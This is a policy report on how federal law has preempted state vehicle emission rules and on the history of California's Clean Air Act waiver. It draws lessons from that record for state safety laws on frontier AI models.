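# State AI safety laws and the record of California's vehicle emissions waivers

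## When federal law overrides state law, and California's exception for cars

In the United States, states have written the first binding safety laws for the most capable AI models, and the federal government has tried to override them. Both sides cite California's vehicle emission standards. Since 1967, federal law has barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, with an exception for California. This report examines what the long record of fights over that exception implies for state AI safety laws.

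A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers usually define it by the computing power used to train it. A frontier safety law regulates the model's developer, not the bank, school or police force that later uses the model. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, described bills in three states aimed at extreme dangers, such as a model that helps an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a large cyberattack. The bills mostly required large developers to be transparent and to protect employees who blow the whistle.

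Most state AI laws cover subjects other than safety. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, according to a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite, and the common subjects were fake sexual imagery and political advertising. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for a federal rule is strongest for model development, because it is a national industry with high up-front costs and large economies of scale. Carmaking also fits that description, which is one reason to take the comparison between the two industries seriously.

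### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's cases by how Congress shows its intent to displace state law.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. Federal meat inspection law, for example, forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules because of that wording, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

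In field preemption, the federal government alone regulates a whole subject, so even a state law that fully agrees with federal law is invalid. Nuclear safety is such a field, but it is narrower than it sounds. The Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until the state was satisfied about storage for spent fuel, because the state's motive was economic.

Conflict preemption invalidates a state law when no one can comply with both it and federal law. In the Supreme Court's example, federal law bans avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state bans those with less than 8 percent, so sellers have no avocados they can legally sell. Conflict preemption also invalidates state laws that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. This second test is much looser, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon it, but so far no majority has agreed.

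This matters most where Congress has written no preemption clause. A company challenging a state law must then argue that Congress displaced it by implication, and Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has warned against concluding too hastily that a federal scheme fills a field. Judges sometimes also presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health and safety. The Court has invoked that presumption inconsistently, so neither side can count on it.

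Federal laws that preempt state law differ in how much room they leave the states. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, states may set stricter water standards than the federal one, but not weaker ones, according to the public health law group ChangeLab Solutions. A federal ceiling is a rule that states may not exceed. Federal regulators once let carmakers choose among airbags and other passive restraints. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that Honda should have installed a driver's airbag, because the claim would have taken away that choice.

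Congress could in principle also bar state rules without replacing them, but it rarely has. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution bars Congress from forbidding states to legislate in a field unless federal law regulates the private actors in that field.

Courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against interstate commerce or unduly burdens it, even where Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

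Federal vehicle standards act as a floor for California, provided the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agrees, and as a ceiling for every other state unless it copies California's standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption Language in Federal Environmental Statutes* ranks provisions from least to most preemptive. It puts those that displace state rules but allow a waiver in their own category, one step short of total preemption.

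### The Clean Air Act scheme, step by step

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act, the main federal statute on air pollution, generally bars state and local governments from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new motor vehicles or their engines. States also may not require their own emissions certificate or inspection before a new vehicle is first sold or registered. These limits apply only to new vehicles, and a vehicle stops being new when its title first passes to the final buyer. States keep their power over how people use and operate vehicles on their roads.

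Section 209(b) allows a waiver of federal preemption for any state that had adopted emission standards (other than for crankcases) before March 30, 1966. Only California qualified, because it had started regulating exhaust before anyone else.

California must first find that its standards, taken "in the aggregate", protect people's health and welfare no less than the federal ones do. "In the aggregate" means that the state compares its whole set of standards with the whole federal set, so one limit can be looser than its federal counterpart if the others make up for it.

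The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state agency that writes the standards, then asks EPA for a waiver. EPA announces the request, holds a public hearing, takes written comments and publishes a decision. California cannot enforce the standard until EPA grants the waiver.

EPA's power to deny a waiver is limited. The statute uses the word "shall," so the agency's administrator must grant the waiver unless he or she finds one of the following.

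1. California's finding about its own standards was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a reasoned basis.
2. California "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
3. The standards and their enforcement procedures are not consistent with section 202(a), under which EPA writes the federal vehicle standards. That section requires attention to technical feasibility, the cost of compliance and the time manufacturers need to prepare.

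A preference for one national standard is not one of the listed grounds, so opponents have had to rely on those that are. When 19 states challenged a 2023 waiver for California's truck rules, they argued, among other things, that section 202(a) guarantees makers of heavy vehicles four years' notice, which California had not given.

The test of need has caused more trouble because "such State standards" can be read in two ways. If the phrase refers to California's vehicle program as a whole, need is easy to show, because the state has some of the worst smog in the country and a great many cars. If it refers to the particular standard under review, California must show that it needs a limit on carbon dioxide, for example, to address conditions peculiar to the state, which is hard to do for a gas that spreads evenly around the globe. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean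 Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) traces how EPA has moved between broader and narrower readings as presidents have changed, even though the wording of the statute has stayed the same.

Congress also provided no express procedure for withdrawing a waiver, as the law firm Holland & Knight noted in *Up In The Air* (2025). EPA nevertheless withdrew one in 2019.

Those who oppose a waiver bear the burden of proof. When EPA approved California's first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2009, its administrator concluded that the opponents "have not met their burden" of showing that the state's conditions were not compelling and extraordinary. Judge Beryl Howell recounts that decision in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on EPA's attempt to have Congress cancel older waivers.

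Challenges to a waiver decision bypass trial courts like Howell's and go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In 1979 that court wrote that Congress had chosen to let California "blaze its own trail with a minimum of federal oversight". An opponent who loses at EPA therefore faces another difficult challenge in court, because the D.C. Circuit's precedents treat granting a waiver as the normal outcome.

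Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, extends the exception to other states. A state with an EPA-approved plan for meeting federal air quality limits may adopt a California standard that has a waiver, without asking EPA's permission, if its version is identical to California's and manufacturers get at least two years' notice. The versions must be identical so that manufacturers face only two sets of standards, the federal and the Californian, however many states join.

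Seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards by 2025. The Congressional Research Service cites CARB's estimate that these places and California together account for 39.7 percent of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles, and 25.4 percent of new registrations of heavy vehicles. Each state chooses which standards to adopt, so a single waiver may affect a smaller share of the market. Still, EPA's ruling on a waiver request affects far more than California. If California has no waiver for a standard, no other state can enforce it either.

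### Fuel economy law as a second line of attack

Opponents of California's greenhouse gas standards can also cite the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 (EPCA), which set up federal fuel economy standards and forbids states to adopt or enforce any law "related to" them. A car emits carbon dioxide in proportion to the fuel it burns, so the main way to cut those emissions is to burn less fuel. For that reason, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs the fuel economy program, concluded in 2019 that a state limit on carbon dioxide from tailpipes is in effect a fuel economy law. It dropped that position two years later. A waiver doesn't clearly resolve the conflict with EPCA, because section 209(b) lets EPA waive only the Clean Air Act's own bar on state standards. Two federal trial courts rejected the EPCA argument in 2007, reasoning that a California standard with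 a waiver has the same status as a federal standard, but their rulings do not bind other courts.

The argument is weak against limits on smog-forming pollutants, because engineers can reduce those with better exhaust treatment without changing fuel use much. That helps explain why California's program ran for decades without a serious legal challenge and then faced a series of them once the state began regulating greenhouse gases.

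### The count of waivers

Since 1967 EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and denied one request outright, according to the Congressional Research Service. EPA issued that denial in 2008 and reversed it the following year. Judge Howell likewise writes that EPA has denied a waiver "in full only once", but this is not independent confirmation, because Howell takes the total from the Service and the single denial from California's own brief. The Service worked from EPA's published list of decisions, though, and nobody seems to dispute the figures.

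Not all of the hundred approvals came from hard-fought disputes. The count includes authorizations, which are the equivalent of waivers for off-road engines, and EPA's confirmations that an amended California rule still falls within an existing waiver. Many of the decisions concerned matters such as warranty terms, test procedures and certification fees.

Not every setback for California appears as a denial. In January 2025, a week before the change of administration in Washington, CARB withdrew its requests for rules on truck fleets and locomotives, along with parts of two others that EPA had not acted on. The waiver that EPA withdrew in 2019 and restored in 2022 counts as a grant. So do the three that Congress cancelled in 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it overturn new agency rules by simple majority.

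## How California won its exception, 1965 to 1977

In July 1943 a dark, acrid haze filled downtown Los Angeles, and people at first took it for a Japanese gas attack. It returned more and more often, mostly in the hot months, stinging eyes and ruining crops. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out that ozone was forming when sunlight acted on unburned hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, both of which the city's cars emitted in large amounts. *Before the Muskie Act*, a detailed timeline on the car history site Ate Up With Motor, covers how California and the carmakers responded.

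For years the carmakers did little. When Los Angeles County supervisor Kenneth Hahn wrote to them in 1953, a General Motors engineer replied that only Los Angeles seemed to have this complaint, so perhaps something other than exhaust was to blame.

In 1959 the state ordered its health department to set exhaust limits. The department chose 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide, cuts of 80 and 60 percent from a car with no controls. A 1960 law created a state board to test control devices and made the limits binding on carmakers one year after the board had approved at least two. The limits would therefore take effect only once there was a way to meet them, but carmakers could not put them off forever by failing to invent a device, because outside firms could submit their own.

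In March 1964 the carmakers' trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, announced that its members aimed to meet the limits starting with their 1967 models. In June the board approved four devices, all from independent firms, and this approval made the limits compulsory for 1966 models. By August the four largest American carmakers had agreed to equip most of their 1966 California cars with their own systems. No carmaker ever fitted any of the independent firms' four devices to its new cars.

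### The carmakers change their minds

Other states had begun with a simpler problem, the gases that leak past an engine's pistons into the crankcase. A cheap valve sends these gases back to be burned. Carmakers had agreed to fit the valve nationwide from the 1963 model year, after the federal health secretary threatened to ask Congress for a law. New York required crankcase controls in 1963, and Colorado followed in 1964. During the 1964 model year, Ford dropped the valve from most of its cars but kept it on those going to states that required it.

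At a Senate hearing in June 1964, the carmakers still argued that smog was a local problem and that other places would not need California's controls. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine asked how many kinds of car they planned to build: "50? For the 50 States?" He then asked the head of the federal air pollution office about their claim, and the official replied with data showing that smog from cars was a national problem.

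Within a year the industry wanted federal action. Congress was by then considering a law, and Fu and Phillips-Robins link the industry's change of position to New York and Pennsylvania, which had started to consider their own emission rules. Jeffrey Fromson's *A History of Federal Air Pollution Control* (1969), a law journal comment written soon after the events, fits that account. Fromson found that the carmakers would have preferred no standards, but would rather have a national standard than risk 50 different ones. They also opposed adopting California's limits nationally.

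Caterpillar, a manufacturer of diesel equipment, disagreed and told the Senate that it favored state regulation over national regulation, according to a history published by the University of Delaware.

The Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965 gave carmakers only part of what they wanted. The Senate passed it by voice vote without debate, and the House passed it 294 to 4. The act required the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which handled air pollution before EPA existed, to set standards for new cars that took feasibility and cost into account. Harry Barr of General Motors had warned a House committee that states tend to keep their own rules even after the federal government acts, but the law had no preemption clause to prevent this.

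HEW published its first exhaust standards on March 30, 1966, for 1968 models. It copied California's limits for all but small engines, and California then relaxed its small-engine limits to match HEW's. For the moment, carmakers faced nearly the same exhaust limits everywhere. But California had already scheduled tighter limits for 1970, including one on nitrogen oxides, which HEW did not regulate. Congress had to decide whether the 1970 limits could take effect.

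### The 1967 bargain

The carmakers asked Congress for a single federal standard that would displace all state standards. The Air Quality Act of 1967, which dealt mainly with regional air quality programs, gave them that in every state except California.

The exception began in the Senate with an amendment by George Murphy, a California Republican, that required HEW to waive preemption for California unless the department made specific findings against the state. Murphy told the Senate that California would serve as "a testing agent for various types of controls" and that the whole country would benefit from the research. This argument gave senators from the other 49 states a reason to vote for something that only California could use. The committee approved the bill unanimously, and the Senate passed it 88 to 0 on July 18, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record.

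California had a harder time in the House. The commerce committee there included John Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, the center of the car industry, and two California Democrats, John Moss and Lionel Van Deerlin. Dingell's version largely let HEW decide whether California should have stricter standards, while Murphy's required HEW to let the state go ahead in most cases. Moss and Van Deerlin set out their own views in the committee's report. Advocates of California's standards argued that strict preemption contradicted the principle, which Congress had affirmed in earlier air pollution laws, that pollution control was primarily the states' job. The State Department objected to any waiver because it would set a precedent for more and might disrupt car imports.

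The Californians got the Senate's approach restored on the House floor. The House then passed the whole bill 362 to 0 on November 2 (Voteview, *90th Congress > House > Vote 190*). That margin is weak evidence of how members felt about California, since the bill also covered grants, research and air quality programs.

Judge Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called Murphy's speech the only comment on the waiver during Congress's deliberations. That can't be right, given the dispute in the House. People who quote only Murphy make the exception sound like an agreed experiment and leave out that Michigan's most determined defender of the car industry tried to weaken it and failed.

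### Why California?

Congress wrote an eligibility test that only California could pass. A state had to have adopted emissions standards before the day HEW published its own, and crankcase standards did not count. New York and Colorado had also acted before that date, but they had adopted only crankcase standards. The wording of the law therefore only partly supports the usual explanation that California got an exception because it regulated first.

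Acting first has not protected other states from being overridden by Congress. In 2016, Vermont had the only state law in force requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, Congress replaced it with a far weaker federal rule, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount.

California had little success to show by 1967. In late 1966 Los Angeles County reported that more than half of 532 new cars tested with exhaust controls exceeded the state's limits, and that their emissions of nitrogen oxides had gone up. But the state did have an agency with staff, test procedures and a schedule of tighter limits, and preemption would have made all of these largely useless for new cars.

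A second explanation is the smog itself. The House committee found California's circumstances "sufficiently different from the Nation as a whole" to justify stricter standards, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Fromson did not believe this, and cited a study of 65 cities that ranked New York, Chicago and Philadelphia as more polluted than Los Angeles. But the study counted all air pollution, including smoke from coal and oil, while Congress was regulating cars, which by one 1967 estimate caused more than 90 percent of the pollution in Los Angeles. The carmakers could not easily dispute California's claim either, because they had insisted for over a decade that Los Angeles was a special case. The argument from local conditions is the part of that claim that applies least well to AI, because the dangers of a frontier model are not concentrated in one city.

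Fromson credited a "powerful lobby" for California's standards, though his only evidence was the result. Some other evidence supports him. Murphy was a Republican, and the Californians who fought Dingell in committee were Democrats. In California, a Democratic governor, Pat Brown, had signed the early smog laws, and his Republican successor, Ronald Reagan, signed the law that created CARB in August 1967. Smog had reached 25 of the state's 58 counties by 1960 and was costing farmers about $8 million a year, so rural politicians wanted controls as much as those from Los Angeles did. Still, California held only 38 of the 435 seats in the House, fewer than New York, so a united delegation could make Congress take up the issue but needed votes from other states to win.

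The three causes probably explain different parts of the outcome. The existing program explains why Congress singled out California and not New York. The smog gave members from other states a reason they could accept, and that reason became part of the legal test. California's delegation explains why Congress required HEW to grant the waiver in most cases instead of adopting Dingell's weaker version. The evidence for the delegation's influence is the thinnest, since the final votes were unanimous.

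### The 1969 antitrust case

While Congress was debating the exception, a federal grand jury was investigating whether the carmakers had conspired to delay pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest, their trade association and several smaller manufacturers.

The case centered on a 1955 agreement among the companies to share pollution control technology without royalties. The government alleged that the companies had used the agreement to keep any of them from offering a device before an agreed date, and that they had tried to delay exhaust controls in California.

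Ate Up With Motor quotes documents that reflect badly on the car industry. In 1959 the industry offered to fit crankcase valves to California cars, days before the state was due to announce its exhaust limits. A research director at American Motors wrote privately that the timing was meant to "possibly slow down any regulatory action". After Chrysler announced in 1962 that it would test a cheap exhaust package on cars sold in California, other members of the industry's association complained in private that it had broken ranks. In March 1964 the secretary of the association's engineering committee wrote of "holding the line" against California's exhaust limits until the 1967 models. Three months later the state approved four devices from outside the industry, and the carmakers could no longer hold out until then.

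The allegations never went to trial. In September 1969 the government settled by consent decree, a court-approved agreement in which the companies admitted nothing. The decree ended the 1955 agreement and barred the companies from exchanging emissions technology or coordinating their publicity about it. Hahn said that the Justice Department had sold Los Angeles "down the river". Judge Jesse Curtis approved the decree anyway, remarking that smog was not a problem courts could deal with. He also sealed the grand jury's records so that other plaintiffs could not use them. California, New York and several cities also sued, and their cases were still in court when the Ninth Circuit addressed them in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

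The settlement came too late to affect the 1967 vote. But the documents weaken one argument for leaving such rules to a single national regulator, which is that the industry will tell the regulator what is feasible. The carmakers had privately agreed on a date, and a state with its own testing program found that an earlier one was possible.

### What Congress changed in 1977

For its first ten years, the exception let California set stricter limits than the federal government on each pollutant, but never looser ones. By the mid-1970s this had become a technical problem, because the state cared most about nitrogen oxides, and engineers doubted that a car could meet both the very low limit California wanted for them and the federal limit for carbon monoxide.

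In 1977 Congress let California trade a looser limit on one pollutant for a stricter limit on another by having its standards judged "in the aggregate". For 1983 models, California planned to allow 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, compared with the federal limit of 1.0, and 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide, compared with the federal 3.4.

Congress also left the judgment about that tradeoff to California. The House committee wrote in its report that EPA needed "clear and compelling evidence" to deny a waiver on the ground that the state had acted unreasonably. Congress let other states with dirty air adopt California's standards, so the exception for one state became an alternative to the federal program.

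The carmakers also gained from the same legislation. On May 26, 1977, the House voted 255 to 139 for an amendment by Dingell that delayed federal car standards for four years and weakened both the nitrogen oxide limit and the warranties on pollution controls, according to LCV's *Clean Air Act III* (1977), a scorecard from an environmental group that opposed the amendment. The House passed the full bill the same day, 326 to 49, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 268*. Congress in effect gave the industry more time on the federal standards and California more freedom to set its own, though it is unclear whether anyone explicitly traded one for the other.

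### Two rulings in August 1979

The carmakers soon tested the new wording in court. In the D.C. Circuit's *Motor and Equipment Mfrs. Ass'n, Inc. v. E.P.A* (1979), General Motors, Chrysler and several trade groups challenged a waiver for rules about car maintenance. Federal law provided for a warranty that required manufacturers to pay for repairs to cars that failed the emission limits, but only if the owner had followed the written maintenance instructions. Manufacturers could therefore avoid paying more easily if they required more maintenance. CARB's staff had found that cars on the road were not controlling emissions as well as they had in certification tests, and thought poor maintenance was one reason. So CARB barred manufacturers from requiring owners to do more maintenance than the manufacturers could perform on the test car.

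These rules did not limit emissions directly, and the manufacturers argued that EPA had no power to waive preemption for them. The court disagreed. It treated the rules as "accompanying enforcement procedures", which the waiver provision expressly mentioned, and it read EPA's power to reject California's rules narrowly. Judge George MacKinnon wrote that Congress meant the state to act as "a kind of laboratory for innovation". The ruling let California regulate how its standards worked in practice as well as set emission limits.

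Two weeks later the same three judges decided a case in which Ford asked to keep selling cars built to California's standards nationwide. Before 1977, a car built for California automatically met the federal limits too, and some manufacturers sold such cars across the country. Under the new California standards, a car might emit too much carbon monoxide to pass the federal test. Ford argued that its California cars were cleaner overall, cost less to build and used less fuel. Fifteen years earlier, Ford and the other carmakers had told Muskie that other places did not need California's controls.

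Wright (1979), writing for the majority in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, ruled against Ford. The court held that meeting California's standards counts as meeting the federal ones only for cars to which California's standards apply, meaning those sold there or in a state that has adopted them. It reasoned that because EPA's role was narrow, no federal official had examined how standards written for California's air would affect the rest of the country, yet Ford's reading would make them an option in all 50 states. Wright allowed that Ford's claims about cost and fuel might well be true, but said the company should take them to Congress.

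MacKinnon dissented, arguing that Congress plainly regarded California's program as the better one, or it would not have let other states adopt it. He thought Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to stop manufacturers from selling the cleaner car elsewhere. This is a reasonable reading of what members expected in 1977. Wright answered that nothing in the law guaranteed that California's program would be better for other states, since California could choose a mix of limits that suited only Los Angeles.

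Both rulings gave California wide discretion within the state, but the same court had restricted that discretion in July. Congress had given very small carmakers two extra years to meet a tighter nitrogen oxide limit, because they had to buy the technology from larger rivals. California's standards gave American Motors no such delay. In *American Motors Corporation v. Blum*, the court threw out that part of the waiver, holding that California could not take away time that Congress had granted.

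## How California's standards spread, 1970 to 2000

The 1979 rulings dealt with what California could require of cars sold in the state, but its standards also affected cars sold elsewhere. EPA used California as a trial market for the catalytic converter, Congress copied California's rule on diagnostic computers, and northeastern states adopted its low-emission standards until the carmakers offered a national deal. But the state's 1990 mandate for electric cars missed every deadline CARB set.

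### A trial market for the catalytic converter

In 1970 Congress went further than California and ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from their 1975 models to at least 90 percent below 1970 levels, although nobody yet knew how. Senator Muskie, the chief sponsor, said the law would ask industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a National Research Council review that Congress requested, calls this technology forcing, which means setting a limit and a deadline that companies can meet only with equipment not yet in wide commercial use. The most likely candidate was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system in which metals such as platinum help burn off the pollutants.

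EPA could postpone the limits by a year if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was not available. Volvo and four American manufacturers applied in 1972, and EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all. The American companies appealed. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit told Ruckelshaus to reconsider, because it judged that wrongly refusing a delay risked more harm than wrongly granting one.

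Ruckelshaus's second decision, which the Senate Committee on Public Works printed in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), explains why California got catalytic converters first. Every carmaker said that catalysts could not meet the 1975 limits in time, but Ford and General Motors thought they could fit them to cars for California and proposed interim limits for the state that would require catalysts. Ruckelshaus agreed to a trial there because he feared that parts shortages and assembly mistakes could disrupt the economy if every factory adopted a new device at once. California suited a trial because it bought about 10 percent of the country's new cars, already had an agency that could enforce separate standards, and had its big cities far from other states.

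The limits that resulted, in grams per mile for 1975 models, were partly California's and partly EPA's:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal limits before the delay | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| California's request | 0.9 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Final limits in California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Final limits elsewhere | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |

EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus thought California's carbon monoxide limit was too loose to guarantee that carmakers would use catalysts, so he refused to waive federal preemption for it and set a stricter federal limit for cars shipped to the state. The usual count of one outright denial leaves out partial refusals like this one. The National Research Council cites four decisions between 1971 and 1975 in which EPA denied California's requests in whole or in part.

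The rest of the country was supposed to follow a year later, but most 1975 cars sold outside California already had catalysts. Time reported in 1973 that Ruckelshaus expected carmakers to need them on only 10 percent of those cars. About 81 percent of all 1975 models sold in the United States had one, according to figures in the National Research Council review, so even if every California car did, nearly four in five of those sold elsewhere did too. Fuel savings may explain why. According to a 1975 statement in the Congressional Record, General Motors had put catalysts in 85 percent of its cars and found that they saved more in fuel than they cost, because engineers could tune the engine for efficiency and leave the catalyst to clean the exhaust.

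California deserves less credit for the catalytic converter than it gets in an essay published by Resilience, which calls the state's early use of its authority "a major reason why catalytic converters are now standard in vehicles". Congress set the target, EPA wrote the carbon monoxide limit that forced catalysts onto California's cars, and carmakers installed them nationwide in the same model year. California supplied a market small enough to risk a trial in and an agency that could police it. The trial also depended on carmakers being able to build a different car for one state. AI developers usually train one frontier model for all their customers, so they could not easily try out a safer way of training in California alone.

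### Congress copies a rule on diagnostics

On-board diagnostics are sensors and software that monitor a car's emission controls and report faults a driver might not notice, such as a failed catalyst. General Motors and Ford put early versions in their 1981 models to make servicing easier. California's regulators realized that the same equipment could detect failing pollution controls, expanded what it had to monitor, and required it on new cars from the 1988 model year. Congress imposed a national requirement in 1990, as Judge Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in the 2026 ruling on older waivers.

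The first onboard diagnostic systems did not check the catalyst itself. California and EPA phased in a second version starting with 1994 models. It checks the catalyst with an extra oxygen sensor placed behind it, and also detects engine misfires and fuel tank leaks. Nearly every light vehicle built since 1996 has this version.

By 1990 carmakers already had to engineer these systems for California, which probably made a national requirement easier for Congress to pass and for the industry to accept. But the main evidence that California caused the federal rule is that it acted first. Two of the largest manufacturers had the technology before any government asked for it, and Congress might have required it anyway.

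The waiver process did not speed the rule's spread. CARB requested a waiver for its second set of diagnostic rules in August 1990, and EPA granted it in October 1996, well after the rules had taken effect with 1994 models. EPA did not rule on California's fuel vapor standards for 1996 to 1998 models until August 1999, after all of those cars had been built. The National Research Council recommended a fast track for uncontroversial requests and a limit of two years or less for the rest.

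### The Northeast adopts the low-emission standards

A 1988 state law required CARB to seek "the maximum degree of emission reduction possible" from vehicles. Two years later CARB adopted its Low-Emission Vehicle program, which had four certification categories, ranging from "transitional low-emission" to "zero-emission", rather than one limit for every car. Carmakers could sell any mix of the four (apart from a separate quota for zero-emission cars) as long as the cars they sold met, on average, a limit on organic gases, the hydrocarbons and related compounds that help form smog. That limit fell from 0.250 grams per mile for 1994 cars to 0.062 for 2003. A company whose average was below the limit earned credits that it could save or sell to another carmaker.

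Carmakers said they could not meet the standards in time. CARB expected the cleaner categories to need electrically heated catalysts, because a cold catalyst does little and most of a modern car's pollution escapes just after the engine starts. Engineers found a cheaper solution by making catalysts from materials that tolerated more heat and mounting them closer to the engine, where they warmed up faster.

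The National Research Council reports widely different forecasts of the program's cost. In 1990 CARB predicted that it would add an average of $170 to the cost of a car built to the federal standard. The carmakers' 1994 estimate, by the consulting firm Sierra Research, was $788. Once the cars were in production, CARB put the actual cost at $120. This is not an independent check, because CARB produced both the low forecast and the final figure. CARB's forecast was also too low for at least one model, the eight-cylinder Ford Crown Victoria, which cost $152 to clean up rather than the predicted $139. Still, CARB's final figure would have to be far too low for the industry's estimate to have been the more accurate one.

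States in the Northeast also had trouble meeting federal limits on ozone, and Congress had barred EPA from tightening national car standards again before the 2004 model year. In October 1991 the 13 members of the Ozone Transport Commission, a regional body Congress had created the year before, pledged to adopt California's program. Massachusetts did so in January 1992, New York that May and Maine in 1993.

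Susan Tierney, the Massachusetts environment secretary, acknowledged that California's standards appealed partly because any pollution cuts the state did not get from cars would have to come from a sector with jobs at stake. Carmakers complained that northeastern states were passing the cost of cleaner air to companies elsewhere. The complaint had merit, and it would also apply to an AI safety law in a state with no AI developers.

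Most of the commission's other members hesitated to adopt the standards. Connecticut decided the program would cost too much, while Pennsylvania and New Jersey would start only if enough of their neighbors did. In February 1994 the commission voted 9 to 4 to ask EPA to impose the standards on the whole region. EPA agreed, but in 1997 the D.C. Circuit overturned EPA's order because Congress had meant adoption under section 177 to be voluntary.

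### The third-vehicle rule in court

Carmakers also sued the states that had gone ahead, relying partly on a condition Congress had added to section 177 in 1990. The condition bars a state that adopts California's standards from doing anything that has the effect of creating a "third vehicle", meaning a car that matches neither the one certified in California nor the federal one. House and Senate negotiators had inserted the condition late, and the committees responsible for the bill had never considered or explained it, so judges had little to guide them.

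The carmakers' most promising argument was about gasoline. California had required cleaner fuel along with cleaner cars, but New York copied only the car standards. Its gasoline contained more sulfur, which stops catalysts from working properly, and the carmakers said they would have to redesign their cars. They also argued that electric cars would perform worse in a northern winter. A federal trial court at first accepted the fuel argument, then decided the issue needed a full trial.

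The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected both arguments in 1994 and 1996. It held that a state creates a third vehicle only if it directly requires a major design change, and that a carmaker that alters its cars to suit local fuel or weather has made a marketing choice. The court wrote that a state "can never violate the third vehicle prohibition" as long as its standards are identical to California's and its enforcement is no more burdensome. On this reading, the 1990 rule adds very little to the older requirement that the standards be identical.

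New York lost only on timing, when the Second Circuit found that the state had given too little notice and made it wait until the 1996 model year. On the same question, the First Circuit let Massachusetts start partway through the 1995 models. The litigation in the two states lasted more than seven years and produced 12 decisions. During that time, other states could not be sure what they were allowed to adopt. EPA had no formal power to settle these disputes, but it filed a brief supporting New York that the National Research Council thought influential.

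### The carmakers offer a national standard

The carmakers also negotiated while they were suing. In the fall of 1993 they offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in every state except California if the northeastern states would drop California's program, especially its electric car mandate. The talks lasted more than four years. Because EPA was barred from setting new standards before 2004, the National Low Emission Vehicle program it completed in early 1998 was voluntary. Carmakers would sell the cleaner cars in the Northeast from 1999 and in the rest of the country outside California from 2001.

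Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused to give up California's standards, and the deal went ahead without them. EPA calculated that it would still reduce pollution in the Northeast more than if every state there had adopted the California program, because some cars on northeastern roads come from other regions and those would now be cleaner too. This was a forecast, and EPA had supervised the talks, but the reasoning is sensible.

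The evidence that state action caused a national standard is much stronger here than for diagnostics, because the carmakers said what they wanted in exchange. The National Research Council concluded that the program "could exist only because of California's leadership" and the right of other states to follow it. The council also drew a lesson that supports the industry's case, which is that carmakers agreed to build cleaner cars than the law required for most of the country to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Their agreement is more convincing evidence of the burden of meeting two standards than any testimony they could give.

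EPA's next binding standards, known as Tier 2, began with 2004 models. EPA borrowed California's fleet averaging and again relied on low-sulfur gasoline, which the state had required since 1996. The council considered the success of California's program the main reason for Tier 2's strictness. EPA projected that in 2030 Tier 2 would prevent 4,300 early deaths and bring $25 billion in benefits, at a cost of $5.3 billion. It did not estimate how much of this gain would be due to California.

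### The mandate for zero-emission cars

The 1990 program also required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of the cars and light trucks that each of the largest carmakers sold in California in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. Only battery cars could realistically qualify, so CARB had in effect picked the technology, whereas elsewhere in the program it had set a limit and let engineers work out how to meet it. CARB repeatedly had to back down from the sales requirement.

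| CARB's decision | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Repealed the requirement for 1998 to 2002 models |
| 1998 | Let the largest carmakers meet up to 60 percent of their quota with extremely clean gasoline cars |
| 2001 | Let them meet another 20 percent with hybrids and similar cars |
| 2003 | Moved the start from 2003 to 2005 and let them meet much of the quota by building their share of about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008 |

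The main problem was the battery. In 1990 CARB expected an electric car in 2000 to cost about as much as a gasoline car, plus $1,350 for batteries. By 1994 it put the difference at $5,000 to $10,000, and by 2000 at about $20,000 for a car that could use freeways. An expert panel told CARB in 2000 that the best available battery would cost at least $9,500 and take a car 70 to 100 miles on a charge. The board voted unanimously that September to keep the mandate, but weakened it again four months later. The 2003 changes settled a lawsuit in which carmakers and dealers had won a preliminary injunction by arguing that federal fuel economy law preempted the mandate.

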